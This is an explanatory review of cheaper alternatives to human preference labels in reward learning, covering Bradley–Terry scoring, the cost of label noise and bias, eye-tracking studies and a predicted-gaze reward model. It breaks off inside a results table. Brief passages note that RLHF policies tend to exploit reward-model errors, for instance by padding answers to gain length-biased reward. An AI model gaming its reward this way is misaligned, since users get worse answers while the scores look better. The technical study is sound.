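# Cheaper alternatives to human preference labels in reward learning: gaze, user behaviour and AI feedback

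## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what an imperfect label is worth

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from examples of their judgment, rather than following a goal that a programmer wrote. Its most familiar use is in chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and then to imitate good answers that people wrote. Developers then collect opinions on the model's own answers and train it towards the ones people like. This last stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

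Human preference labels mostly come from comparisons, in which a paid annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This is easier than writing a perfect answer, but it still takes a person's time, and a training run may use hundreds of thousands of such choices. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper signals. Some use implicit feedback, meaning things people do when nobody has asked them for a judgment, such as where their eyes rest or which passage they copy. Others have a second AI model do the judging. A cheaper signal might replace human labels, or it might only improve a model that still needs them, and evidence that it improves such a model does not show that it can replace the labels. Researchers usually test both claims against human labels, which are expensive and quite often wrong.

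### From comparisons to scores

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt someone judged better. A reward model learns from many such labels to give any single response a score. Developers usually build one from a pretrained language model. They replace the output layer, which predicts the next word, with a small component that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into one number. Other designs include reward models that output their verdict as text, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also covers.

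The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give it in this form, where r(A) is the score of response A:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons, one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%, and one that scores half a point lower wins 38%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to every score would change none of them, so a reward score means nothing by itself.

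Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising, over all labelled pairs, the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are level, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. A confident mistake therefore changes the parameters much more than a narrow one. Most pairs have only one label or a few, but the same parameters score every response, so the model combines evidence from similar pairs. If A wins 80% of comparisons of a certain kind, the loss is lowest when A scores 1.39 points higher. If A wins 60%, the best gap is 0.41. The scores thus reflect how often people prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a long line of proofs that this procedure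 recovers the true scores when choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, though they may not.

In RLHF, the policy (the model being trained) then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with high scores. Without a constraint, this process tends to find answers that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting version.

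Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Liu and colleagues show that, for the best policy under that penalised objective, a response's score is the sum of two terms. The first is a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, the probability the policy gives the response divided by the probability the starting model gave it. The second depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The remaining difference goes into the loss above, and training raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, so a mistaken label affects the policy directly.

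### What human labels cost

Published prices for one human preference label run from ten cents to more than ten dollars. A textbook that shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), puts the 2026 price of a human label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of an AI label at less than a cent. Its example of a smaller contract with a data vendor comes to about $500,000. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of open reward models, estimates 10 to 70 cents a pair, with each pair taking an annotator between ten seconds and five minutes. Time was also a constraint in that project, where fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that pace, 100,000 labels take most of a year.

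AI labels have been cheaper than human labels from the start, but estimates of the gap vary. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put a human label at 67 cents and a GPT-4 label at 6 cents, excluding the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labeller. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports a wider gap. Crowd workers cost $720 for 2,000 comparisons, or 36 cents each, while ChatGPT cost $100 for about 50,000, or a fifth of a cent each. In *HRLAIF* (2024), three annotators cost ¥6.3 for a single pair, while AI labels covering all nine responses to a prompt, or 36 possible pairs, cost ¥0.32. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) uses figures of 50 cents to a dollar for a human annotation and a tenth of a cent to a cent for an AI one. The survey *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) repeats an estimate that Meta spent around $8 million in total on preference data for Llama 2, its 2023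 model.

At a price ratio of a hundred to one, cheap labels can be much less accurate than expensive ones and still be worth using. How much less accurate depends partly on how accurate the expensive ones are.

### How often people agree

Experts often disagree about which of two reports is better. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them picked the same report 71.4% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so researchers often report kappa, which is 0 at chance agreement and 1 at perfect agreement. Here kappa was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and regulation, and 0.35 for the arts.

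Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found kappas of 0.27 and 0.39, using a version of the statistic that counts large disagreements more heavily. Other published kappas are much higher, mostly because of data cleaning. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control, which included keeping only the three annotations most in agreement. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report 0.89 after discarding outlying votes and then dropping samples on which even the three closest votes were far apart. That figure describes the filtered data and is a poor guide to how well two people will agree on a new pair.

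People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, and the overall figure could easily be ten points off either way, but the pattern is what one would expect if people choose almost at random between answers they find similarly good.

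Some disagreement between annotators reflects different preferences, such as for short or long answers, rather than error. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of contested pairs by hand and concluded that over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as level of detail, complexity or a vague prompt. Verbosity figured in 38% of the contested MultiPref pairs and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while outright errors in a response figured in 14% and 24%. Training a reward model on the majority vote discards information about these disagreements. In their tests, the scores such models gave the two responses differed by about as much on contested pairs as on pairs where everyone agreed.

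Because people cannot consistently reproduce the labels, no substitute will reach 100% preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which a model predicts the winner people chose. A model can still exceed the rate at which two annotators agree, because that rate includes the errors of both, whereas a model can average over many people and predict the popular answer more reliably than any one of them. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which panels of five designers judged AI-generated graphics, makes this explicit. A randomly chosen rater sides with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time, and a model can beat that figure by consistently choosing the more popular option on pairs where the typical rater is unsure. The research-report study is therefore too strict when it treats its 71.4% agreement rate as a "practical upper bound" and notes that its best model, at 65.68%, has closed most of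 the gap.

### What random error costs

Random error means label mistakes that have nothing to do with the content of the responses. Its price is easy to work out. Suppose error-free labels would favour response A with probability p, and mistakes flip a share e of all labels. A then wins in two ways, by a correct label in its favour or by a flipped label that should have gone to B:

observed win rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

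Subtract one half from both sides and the effect is plainer:

observed win rate − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Label errors multiply A's lead by 1 − 2e, so A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. For example, if A is truly preferred 55% of the time (p = 0.55) and 20% of labels are wrong (e = 0.2), its measured lead over 50% falls from five percentage points to three.

Detecting a smaller lead requires more labels. The chance variation in a win rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so a lead three-fifths the size requires (5/3)², or about 2.8, times as many. In general, for p near one half, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 2e)².

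| Share of labels that are right | e | 1 − 2e | Labels needed to match one error-free label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| 68% | 0.32 | 0.36 | 7.7 |
| 64% | 0.36 | 0.28 | 12.8 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 100 |

As the error rate e increases, the number of labels needed rises slowly at first and then very fast. The multiplier is larger for lopsided pairs, but those pairs need few labels to begin with. At e = 0.2, for example, it is 5.9 for a pair with p = 0.9, compared with 2.8 for an evenly matched pair.

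The table also applies to human labels. If two annotators make errors independently at the same rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². It follows that (1 − 2e)² = 2 × agreement − 1. If all disagreement among the research-report experts were random error, their 71.4% agreement would mean that each was right about 83% of the time, and that it took 2.3 of their labels to match an error-free one. On the same assumption, the participants who agreed with themselves 68% of the time were right about 80% of the time, so the second row of the table roughly describes a human annotator.

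The same algebra corrects the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy. If every pair had the same error rate, a perfect predictor would match 83% of the experts' individual labels. If the experts were unanimous on some pairs and guessed at random on the rest, it would match only 71%. The true ceiling for matching single labels is between those figures, and the ceiling for matching the majority of three labels is higher.

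If we consider only random error, very inaccurate labels can be much better value than human ones. At one cent each, labels that are right 64% of the time provide the equivalent of one error-free label for 13 cents. Human labels that cost a dollar each and are right 83% of the time provide the same for about $2.30.

Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels mostly bear this out. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), randomly flipping about 30% of labels barely changed the accuracy of reward models. Their confidence fell, as expected, because with e = 0.3 no response can win more than 70% of its recorded comparisons, so the gaps between fitted scores narrow but their order stays the same. On one dataset, the mismatch between the models' confidence and their actual accuracy shrank from 0.183 to 0.086. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter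 Llama scored 0.804 on the benchmark RewardBench with a quarter of its training labels randomised, close to its score on clean data. Since a random label is right about half the time, only about an eighth of those labels were wrong. The score fell to about chance (0.532) only when every label was random. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated labels, of which 33.6% differed from their noiseless versions. The results still followed the same scaling curve as with noiseless labels, though the fit was slightly less tight, and the theory behind the curve predicts it under noise only at larger numbers of comparisons.

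Policies can also improve when trained on noisy labels. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), a small Qwen model trained with ordinary DPO after 40% of the labels had been flipped still beat the starting model in 62.0% of comparisons judged by GPT-5. Three human annotators, judging responses to 100 of the test prompts, put the win rate at 62.6%.

People's labelling errors depend on the content of the responses, contrary to what we have assumed so far. Following work in psychology, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. This dependence is fairly harmless because the error rate approaches one half on close pairs but never exceeds it, so the better response is still chosen more often than not. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu,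 Ye and colleagues, 2025) allows a worse kind of error, where the probability of a flipped label varies with features of the pair. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise simulates random and feature-dependent flips as separate problems. Errors become dangerous when the labeller is wrong more than half the time on a recognisable class of pairs.

### What systematic bias costs

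Length bias is the standard example. Suppose the longer of two answers is padded, and people's true score for it is 0.5 lower than for the shorter one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, they prefer the longer answer 38% of the time. A labeller that judges exactly as people do, but adds 0.8 to the longer answer's score, rates it 0.3 higher than the shorter one and prefers it 57% of the time.

Collecting more of these labels makes the wrong result more certain. With 100 labels the longer response comes out ahead more than nine times in ten, and with 1,000 it practically always does. The labeller in the table that is right only 64% of the time, but makes its errors at random, would favour the longer response in 47% of comparisons. That is a weak signal in the right direction, and it becomes clear with enough labels.

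*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates the general case of a biased labeller. Each response has 20 features, and its true score is a weighted sum of them. The labeller uses the true weights plus a bias in one fixed direction, which could favour length, bullet points or agreement with the user. As a reward model trains on more of these labels, it fits the biased weights more closely. A small sample of human labels can reveal the bias and help remove it, but more labels from the same source cannot.

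Preference accuracy can fail to reveal this bias. The bonus of 0.8 changes the label only when the shorter answer is truly better by less than 0.8, so a labeller with this bias may still agree with people on most pairs. But a policy trained against the resulting reward model can raise its score by making its answers longer, so a bias that corrupts a modest share of labels can affect nearly every answer the policy gives.

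Not every systematic distortion does this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested a systematic shift in the ratings and found that benchmark scores barely changed. Shifting ratings along a scale doesn't necessarily change which response wins. Label flips that depend on the prompt and responses can do more harm. In *Unbiased Alignment*, DPO's win rate over the starting model was 68.7% when an average of 20% of labels were flipped this way, and 56.4% when the average was 40%.

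The textbook's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data is the reverse. If that holds, human labels are worth far more than their accuracy alone would suggest. But human preference data can still pass biases on to a model, and the textbook lists flattery, verbosity and formatting habits among them.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some human labels do not record a preference at all. One annotator in their data rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. That looks like random error, but their second finding looks systematic. Among people rating how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and filtering out the least consistent annotators flipped the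 majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link may come from the scale itself, since somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, removing the noisiest annotators moves the average in one direction, so their noise does not cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Four tests for a substitute

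The first test of any substitute is its cost for the same amount of information. If a substitute label costs a tenth as much as a human label but 12.8 are needed to match one error-free label, it is more expensive than a near-perfect human label, though it may still be cheaper than an ordinary annotator's. The cost also includes equipment and setup, which matter more for an eye tracker than for a log of clicks.

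Random guessing gives a preference accuracy of 50%. The highest achievable accuracy depends on the dataset and how its makers filtered it, so 66% can be a strong result on one dataset and a weak one on another.

Two equally accurate labellers can still differ greatly in value if one makes scattered mistakes and the other is biased, for example by always erring in favour of long answers. To detect such a bias, researchers can examine the pairs on which the substitute labeller and people disagree, and check whether the wrongly preferred responses have something in common.

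The last test is the effect on the trained policy, because a reward model that ranks a fixed set of answers well may still misjudge the new answers a policy produces when trained to maximise its reward. If the AI labeller that supplied the training labels also grades the finished policy, any bias towards longer answers that the policy has learned from it will look like improvement. A convincing test therefore has people compare the new policy's answers with those of a policy trained using human labels.

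## What recorded eye movements show about a person's preference

An eye tracker uses a camera, usually infrared, and software to work out which point on a screen a person is looking at. Gaze is an attractive source of implicit feedback because annotators already have to look at both responses before choosing one, so recording it takes no extra effort from them. Psychologists have also known for decades that people tend to look at the thing they are about to choose. How well gaze can replace a preference label depends on what the tracker measures and how the screen presents the options.

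### From raw gaze to words

A reader's eyes rest on one spot for a few tenths of a second (a fixation), then jump to another (a saccade). Readers take in text almost entirely during fixations. A saccade back to earlier text is called a regression.

*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) presents eye movements from people judging chatbot answers, with three standard measures for each word. These are the duration of the first fixation on the word, the number of fixations on it, and total reading time, which is the summed duration of all those fixations, including any made when the reader goes back to the word (a regression). First fixation duration mainly reflects the work of recognising a word, while total reading time also reflects the work of making sense of it in its sentence.

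Eye trackers record a stream of screen coordinates, often 60 a second. Software groups these coordinates into fixations, then draws a box around each word and assigns each fixation to the nearest box.

Recorded gaze coordinates always contain some error, even after calibration, in which the participant looks at several known points before a session so that the software can learn to convert eye position into screen position. *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 0.76 degrees after calibration, or about 8 millimetres at the study's viewing distance. An error of that size hardly matters if the target is a large picture, as in that study, but it can put a fixation on the wrong line of ordinary text.

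Recorded positions also shift gradually up or down during a session, which is called vertical drift. To correct it, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues moved a fixation back to the previous line if it seemed to land on a different line but further to the right than the fixation before it. This makes sense for someone reading steadily from left to right, but it wrongly moves fixations when a reader really did skip ahead. The researchers also had participants look at a cross before each response, and used any error at the cross to shift the fixations that followed if that brought them closer to words.

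He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, used very large type so that small measurement errors would not matter. They checked the quality of each calibration on screen but did not save it, so other researchers cannot use it to exclude bad recordings. To check their data, they tested for a well-established effect, that readers look longer at words to which a language model assigns low probability. The correlation was in the expected direction but very weak, at 0.07.

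### Reading one response at a time

The 24 participants in OASST-ETC compared answers to prompts from OASST1, a public set of chatbot conversations in which volunteers had ranked the answers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues selected 360 prompts and took the two answers ranked furthest apart for each. Participants read and rated one answer, then the other, and chose the one they preferred. They could skip prompts they felt unqualified to judge, which left 326 pairs with data. Up to three people read each pair, and the analysis averages their gaze data.

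Readers spent more total time per word on rejected responses, with longer first fixations and more fixations per word. All three differences were statistically significant but small, between 0.17 and 0.20 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, then with an effect of 0.20, the rejected response had the longer reading time per word in about 58% of pairs. A labeller that is right 58% of the time, with random errors, needs about 39 labels to match one error-free label.

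"Rejected" here refers to the volunteers' ranking. The participants' own choices agreed with that ranking only 58% of the time, and 42% in one group of three readers, even though the two answers in each pair were supposed to be far apart. The study therefore links readers' gaze to other people's preferences and does not test whether a reader's gaze matches that reader's own choice.

The comparison of chosen and rejected responses also doesn't adjust for response length or word length. The chosen responses were much longer than the rejected ones. Readers pay more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest, as *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) found with users of a chatbot interface, and this alone would lower the average time per word on a longer response. The chosen responses also had slightly longer words, which would raise the average because people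 look at long words for longer.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues then repeated the analysis with predicted gaze. They estimated the same measures from the text alone, using a language model that other researchers had trained on recordings of people reading ordinary sentences.

| Measure, per word | Recorded, all pairs | Predicted, all pairs | Recorded, pairs with three readers | Predicted, pairs with three readers |
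|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.09 (n.s.) |
| First fixation duration | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 (n.s.) |
| Number of fixations | 0.17 | 0.06 (n.s.) | 0.25 | 0.01 (n.s.) |

The numbers are effect sizes in standard deviations, and "n.s." means not statistically significant. For every number given, readers looked more at the rejected response. The last two columns cover the 107 pairs labelled "unanimous" in the study, which seems to mean that all three readers in a group judged them, whether or not they agreed.

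None of the predicted differences is significant on those 107 pairs. For first fixation duration, this is mostly due to sample size, since the effect is nearly as large as before and just misses the usual threshold (p = 0.051). But for total reading time and number of fixations, the recorded effect is several times larger than the predicted one. Either people's reading reflects something about the responses that the prediction model misses, or the model is poor at this kind of text because it learned from only 800 sentences. Either way, predicted gaze depends only on the words, so it cannot show what a particular reader liked. Some researchers still feed it to reward models, hoping it will help the models pick out the words that matter.

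There is some evidence that training a reward model on human preferences does not automatically make it attend to the words people look at. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared the time people spent on each word with language models' attention, the weight the models give that word in their internal calculations. BERT, an older model that processes text in both directions, matched human readers better than newer models built to generate text. The plain version of Llama 3.1 generally matched them better than a reward model built on it. These results don't show that a model that matched human readers more closely would predict preferences better.

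The GREAT dataset, by He and colleagues, has fewer texts and more readers for each one. 38 students on English-language degree courses read pairs drawn from 39 short chatbot texts, which averaged 65 words. They read the two texts in turn, then saw both together and rated their preference on a five-point scale. After data cleaning, 487 of the 570 pair readings remained.

The main analysis predicts the scores that earlier annotators gave each text in MT-Bench, the dataset the texts came from. Three eye measures (looking time per pixel of text, total fixation time and number of regressions, or backward eye movements) together explained 9.9% of the variance in those scores. Surprisal, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, explained 6.2%, and all four measures together explained 11.9%. On held-out data, adding the eye measures to surprisal raised the explained variance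 from 9.2% to 12.5%. The statistical models account for differences between readers and between the language models that wrote the texts, but not between individual texts. Hundreds of readings of the same 39 texts are therefore counted as independent evidence about text quality, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

In a second experiment, closer to reward modelling, He and colleagues trained a small network to predict the readers' own ratings from a frozen LLaMA model's representation of the text, with and without the eye measures. On strong preferences, adding the eye measures raised preference accuracy from 60.1% to 63.9%. Strong preferences make up only about 30% of the data, or some 146 readings, so the gain amounts to five or six more correct predictions. Two of the four combinations of eye measures they tried reached significance, both narrowly (p = 0.039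 and 0.046). When they trained and tested on all the data, including weak preferences and ties, the best combination raised accuracy from 50.5% to 51.7%.

The text-only baseline was also weak, and gaze might improve a better one by less. The network learned from the readers' explicit ratings, so this is at most evidence that gaze can improve a model that still needs labels. The network also needed a new eye recording for every pair it judged.

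### The gaze cascade

The link between gaze and choice is stronger when people can look back and forth between two options. Papadopoulos and colleagues showed 30 people a text prompt and two images that an AI had generated from it. Each person judged 60 pairs, giving 1,800 trials. They pressed an arrow key to choose an image and then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A choice took 11 seconds on average.

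Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003) described the gaze cascade in *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, using pairs of faces. For most of the time before they pressed a key to choose, people divided their gaze about evenly between the two faces. Roughly a second before the key press, their gaze began to shift towards the face they would choose, and when they pressed the key they were looking at it about 80% of the time.

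The last fixation before the key press predicted the choice with 76% accuracy. A model with 23 gaze measures did no better (75.1%), and the first fixation predicted the choice no better than chance. When the researchers removed the location of the last fixation from the model, accuracy fell to 67.6% (confidence interval 61% to 74%). They conclude that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial as well as at the end.

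That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The reduced model omits the location of the last fixation, but its other measures, such as total looking time and number of visits, still include the final second. Suppose the chosen image's share of gaze rises steadily from 50% to 80% over that second. It then gets 0.65 seconds of looking against 0.35 for the other image, a lead of 0.3 seconds. Over the whole trial, the chosen image led by only 0.17 seconds (2.30 against 2.13). The real lead in the last second must be smaller than 0.3 seconds, since people also glance at the prompt, but it could still account for the entire difference. A better test would delete the last second or two of every recording and recompute all the measures.

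Shimojo and colleagues argued that people look more at what they like, and that looking in turn increases their liking. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* reports that in one of their experiments, making people shift their gaze to one face more often than to the other moved preferences towards it by about 10%. Simply showing the face for longer had no such effect.

A widely used mathematical version of the idea is the attentional drift-diffusion model. It assumes that people add up noisy evidence over time and choose when the total reaches a limit. While someone looks at the left option, each step changes the total x by

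d(r_left − θ r_right) + noise

where r_left and r_right are the values of the options and d sets the speed. The person chooses left if x reaches +1 and right if it reaches −1. While they look at the right option, θ multiplies r_left instead. The standard estimate of θ is 0.3, which means that people discount whatever they are not looking at by 70%.

In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) tested this model on data from earlier experiments in which hungry people chose between snacks. Since θ multiplies value, the last fixation should matter more when both snacks are desirable, but in four datasets it did not. The model also implies that people who chose the snack they had rated lower must have looked at it for an unusually long time, but they had not.

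Zylberberg and colleagues propose that much of the late gaze shift happens after the decision. On their account, a person settles on an option and then looks at it before pressing the key. The shift is sudden in a single trial, but its timing varies, so the average over many trials rises gradually. If this is right, the share of gaze on the chosen item should keep rising just after the key press, and it does. The explanation also fits the small effects of manipulating attention in experiments, which typically moves choices by only two to four percentage points from an even split.

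However, their model underestimates how well earlier gaze predicts choice. In trials with only two or three looks, a longer first look made people more likely to choose that snack, which the model does not account for. Gaze before the final jump therefore gives some information about the choice, though less than the cascade suggests.

### Why long looking can mean opposite things

In OASST-ETC, people spent more time per word on responses that others had rejected. Readers slow down when a text is difficult or confusing, so the extra time may be a sign of effort. In the image study, people spent more time on the image they chose, perhaps because people look at an option when they are about to select it.

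People can look longer at the option they are about to select even when they like it less. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) had 31 hungry people choose between snacks. They looked longer at the better snack when asked which they would like to eat, but at the worse one when asked which they would rather not eat. A second group showed the same reversal when picking the circle with more dots or the one with fewer. The reversal remained when the researchers removed the last two fixations, so it did not depend on the jump in gaze at the end.

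Studies disagree on whether gaze bias is specific to preference. *The effect of gaze-contingent stimulus elimination on preference judgments* recounts that the original gaze cascade, a growing tendency to look at the option about to be chosen, appeared when people picked the more attractive face but not when they picked the less attractive one. Several later studies found the same bias in tasks unrelated to preference, and *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* concludes that it reflects visual decision-making in general. The later evidence is more convincing. If it is right, annotators told to mark the worse or more harmful of two responses will tend to look longer at the one they dislike, and a reward model that treats longer looking as a sign of preference would be trained to favour that response.

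| Study and measure | Display | Time on the preferred item |
|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, reading time per word | One at a time | Less |
| He and colleagues, looking time per pixel | One at a time | More |
| He and colleagues, total fixation time | One at a time | Less |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, total time per image | Side by side | More |
| Sepulveda and colleagues, choosing a snack to eat | Side by side | More |
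| Sepulveda and colleagues, choosing a snack to reject | Side by side | Less |

The way responses are displayed explains part of the pattern. When they appear one after the other, readers can't look back at their favourite before deciding, so reading effort should be the main influence on gaze. When both are on screen, the main influence is the shift of gaze towards the selected response. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* also reports that users read the left response faster than the right when the two are side by side. Experimenters can cancel this out by randomising positions, but it would systematically bias logs from an interface with a fixed layout.

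The link between looking time and preference can also change sign depending on whether time is measured in total or per word. Suppose someone reads a good answer of 80 words at 0.25 seconds a word and a bad one of 50 words at 0.30 seconds a word. The good answer gets less time per word but more in total, 20 seconds against 15. Anyone who turns looking time into a reward has to choose between these measures, which would give this pair opposite labels.

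Neither distinction fully explains the results from GREAT, where the two measures have opposite signs in a single experiment. He and colleagues' first hypothesis was that people would read better texts faster, spending less time per pixel, but better texts received more time per pixel. They still count this as support for the hypothesis because, they say, long looking shows engagement. Better texts also had less total fixation time, which they count as support for another hypothesis, that long looking shows effort. If a long look can mean either engagement or effort, almost any result would have confirmed one of the two.

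Differences in text length might explain why the studies disagree. If better texts in GREAT got less time in total but more per pixel, they were probably shorter. In OASST-ETC, the preferred responses were longer and got less time per word. Both results would follow if people spend less time per word on longer texts, regardless of which text they prefer. However, He and colleagues found higher total surprisal for the better texts. Total surprisal normally grows with length, so this counts against the better texts being shorter. Comparing texts of equal length would show whether looking time still varies with preference.

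### Whether late gaze saves any labour

The most accurate gaze signal comes about a second before the key press, by which time the annotator has already read the prompt and examined both options. Recording gaze instead of the key press would therefore save at most about one second in eleven.

Replacing the key press with gaze would also make the label worse. If the last fixation matches the person's choice 76% of the time and the errors are random, it takes 3.7 gaze labels to match one key press. At ten seconds each, those labels take 37 seconds of an annotator's time, compared with 11 for the key press. The model without the last fixation matches the choice 67.6% of the time, so it would need about eight labels. Papadopoulos and colleagues call it premature to train reward models on gaze alone, partly because the cascade starts so late.

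Gaze would save much more if it came from people who were reading for their own purposes and had not been asked for a judgment. But someone reading a single chatbot answer has no second option to look at and no choice to make, so there is no reason to expect a gaze cascade. The remaining signal is the reading time on each word, which pointed to the preferred response in perhaps 58% of pairs in OASST-ETC, where participants were deliberately evaluating the answers. All three studies also used dedicated eye trackers calibrated for each participant, and webcams, which are cheaper, have yet to match them.

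### Gaze as a measure of confidence

Papadopoulos and colleagues think gaze is more useful as a supplement to the key press. A preference label does not show how sure the person was. In their experiment, people who were unsure moved their eyes between the images more often, 0.38 times a second when confidence was low and 0.31 when it was high. The number of switches in a trial distinguished high-confidence choices from the rest with 66.1% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common category. The cascade looked much the same at every level of confidence, so it did not help.

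This signal has an advantage over looking time because its direction seems stable. Sepulveda and colleagues also found that more frequent switching went with lower confidence, whether people were choosing the snack they wanted or the one they did not.

Gaze switching has cheaper alternatives, though. Response time, which any annotation website can log for free, separated confident from uncertain trials with 58.1% accuracy. The gap between the two signals is narrower on a measure that does not depend on a cutoff between the two categories. Given one confident and one uncertain trial, switching ranks them correctly 70% of the time and response time 66%. Annotators can also say how sure they are, as these participants did with one extra key press. Gaze would be most valuable if it revealed unreliable labels that people felt sure about, but the experiment could not show this because it used reported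 confidence as its standard.

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest using gaze to give confident labels more weight in training, to filter out uncertain ones, or to send uncertain ones to a second annotator. The ideal weight for a label is proportional to 1 − 2e, where e is the probability that the label is wrong. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found inconsistencies when people judged the same pairs twice. If these are random error, 1 − 2e is about 0.69 for "much better" labels and 0.41 for "slightly better" ones. With equal numbers of each kind, perfect weighting would help roughly as much as collecting 6% more labels. If gaze sorts them with 66% accuracy, the gain falls below 1%. Even if confident labels were always right and uncertain ones were coin flips, weighting by gaze would help only about as much as collecting 10% more labels.

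Filtering out the pairs that people are unsure about also removes useful data. People are often unsure because the two options are about equally good, and a reward model needs such pairs to learn to give similar scores. Without them, it trains mostly on clear wins and learns score gaps that are too wide. Getting a second opinion instead avoids this, because when two annotators disagree about a close pair, their labels accurately record that it is close. Gaze could help developers decide which pairs are worth the extra expense, though response time could serve much of the same purpose without an eye tracker.

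## Predicted gaze in reward models and policy training

A reward model has to score thousands of new answers that nobody has read, so there are no eye movements to record. Researchers therefore use predicted gaze, which another model computes from the text alone. It costs almost nothing, and several studies report that it makes reward models more accurate or policy training faster. The reward models in these studies still train on preference labels, so the studies can show at most that predicted gaze improves a model that needs labels.

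### GazeReward

In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) built GazeReward, a reward model that receives predicted reading measures along with the text. It works in three steps.

First, a frozen model (one that training does not change) predicts how a reader would look at each token, a word or piece of a word, in the prompt and response. The researchers tried two predictors. One has 17.5 million parameters and predicts only total reading time. The other has 125 million and predicts five measures: total reading time, first fixation duration, number of fixations, the share of readers who look at the word, and go-past time, which runs from the first look at a word until the eyes move past it to the right. Both were trained on public eye-tracking recordings of people reading ordinary English sentences.

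Second, a small network with 0.53 million parameters turns each token's measures, one to five numbers, into a much longer list of numbers. The list is as long as the text embedding, the language model's starting representation of a token.

Third, the gaze embeddings join the text embeddings in one of two ways. GazeAdd adds the two together, token by token. This is awkward because the two models split words differently. One splits "astrophotography" into three tokens and the other into five, so the software totals the word's predicted reading time and divides it equally among the five. GazeConcat puts the gaze embeddings in front of the text as a separate sequence, with special markers at each end.

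Everything after that is ordinary reward modelling with human preference labels. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared each gaze model with one that had the same starting point and labels but no gaze input. They used two datasets, OASST1 and HelpSteer2, and also tested the models trained on OASST1 on the RewardBench benchmark.

| Starting model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, best with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, best with gaze | RewardBench, text only | RewardBench, best with gaze |
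|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 | 70.2 | 54.7 | 62.3 | 46.9 | 58.4 |
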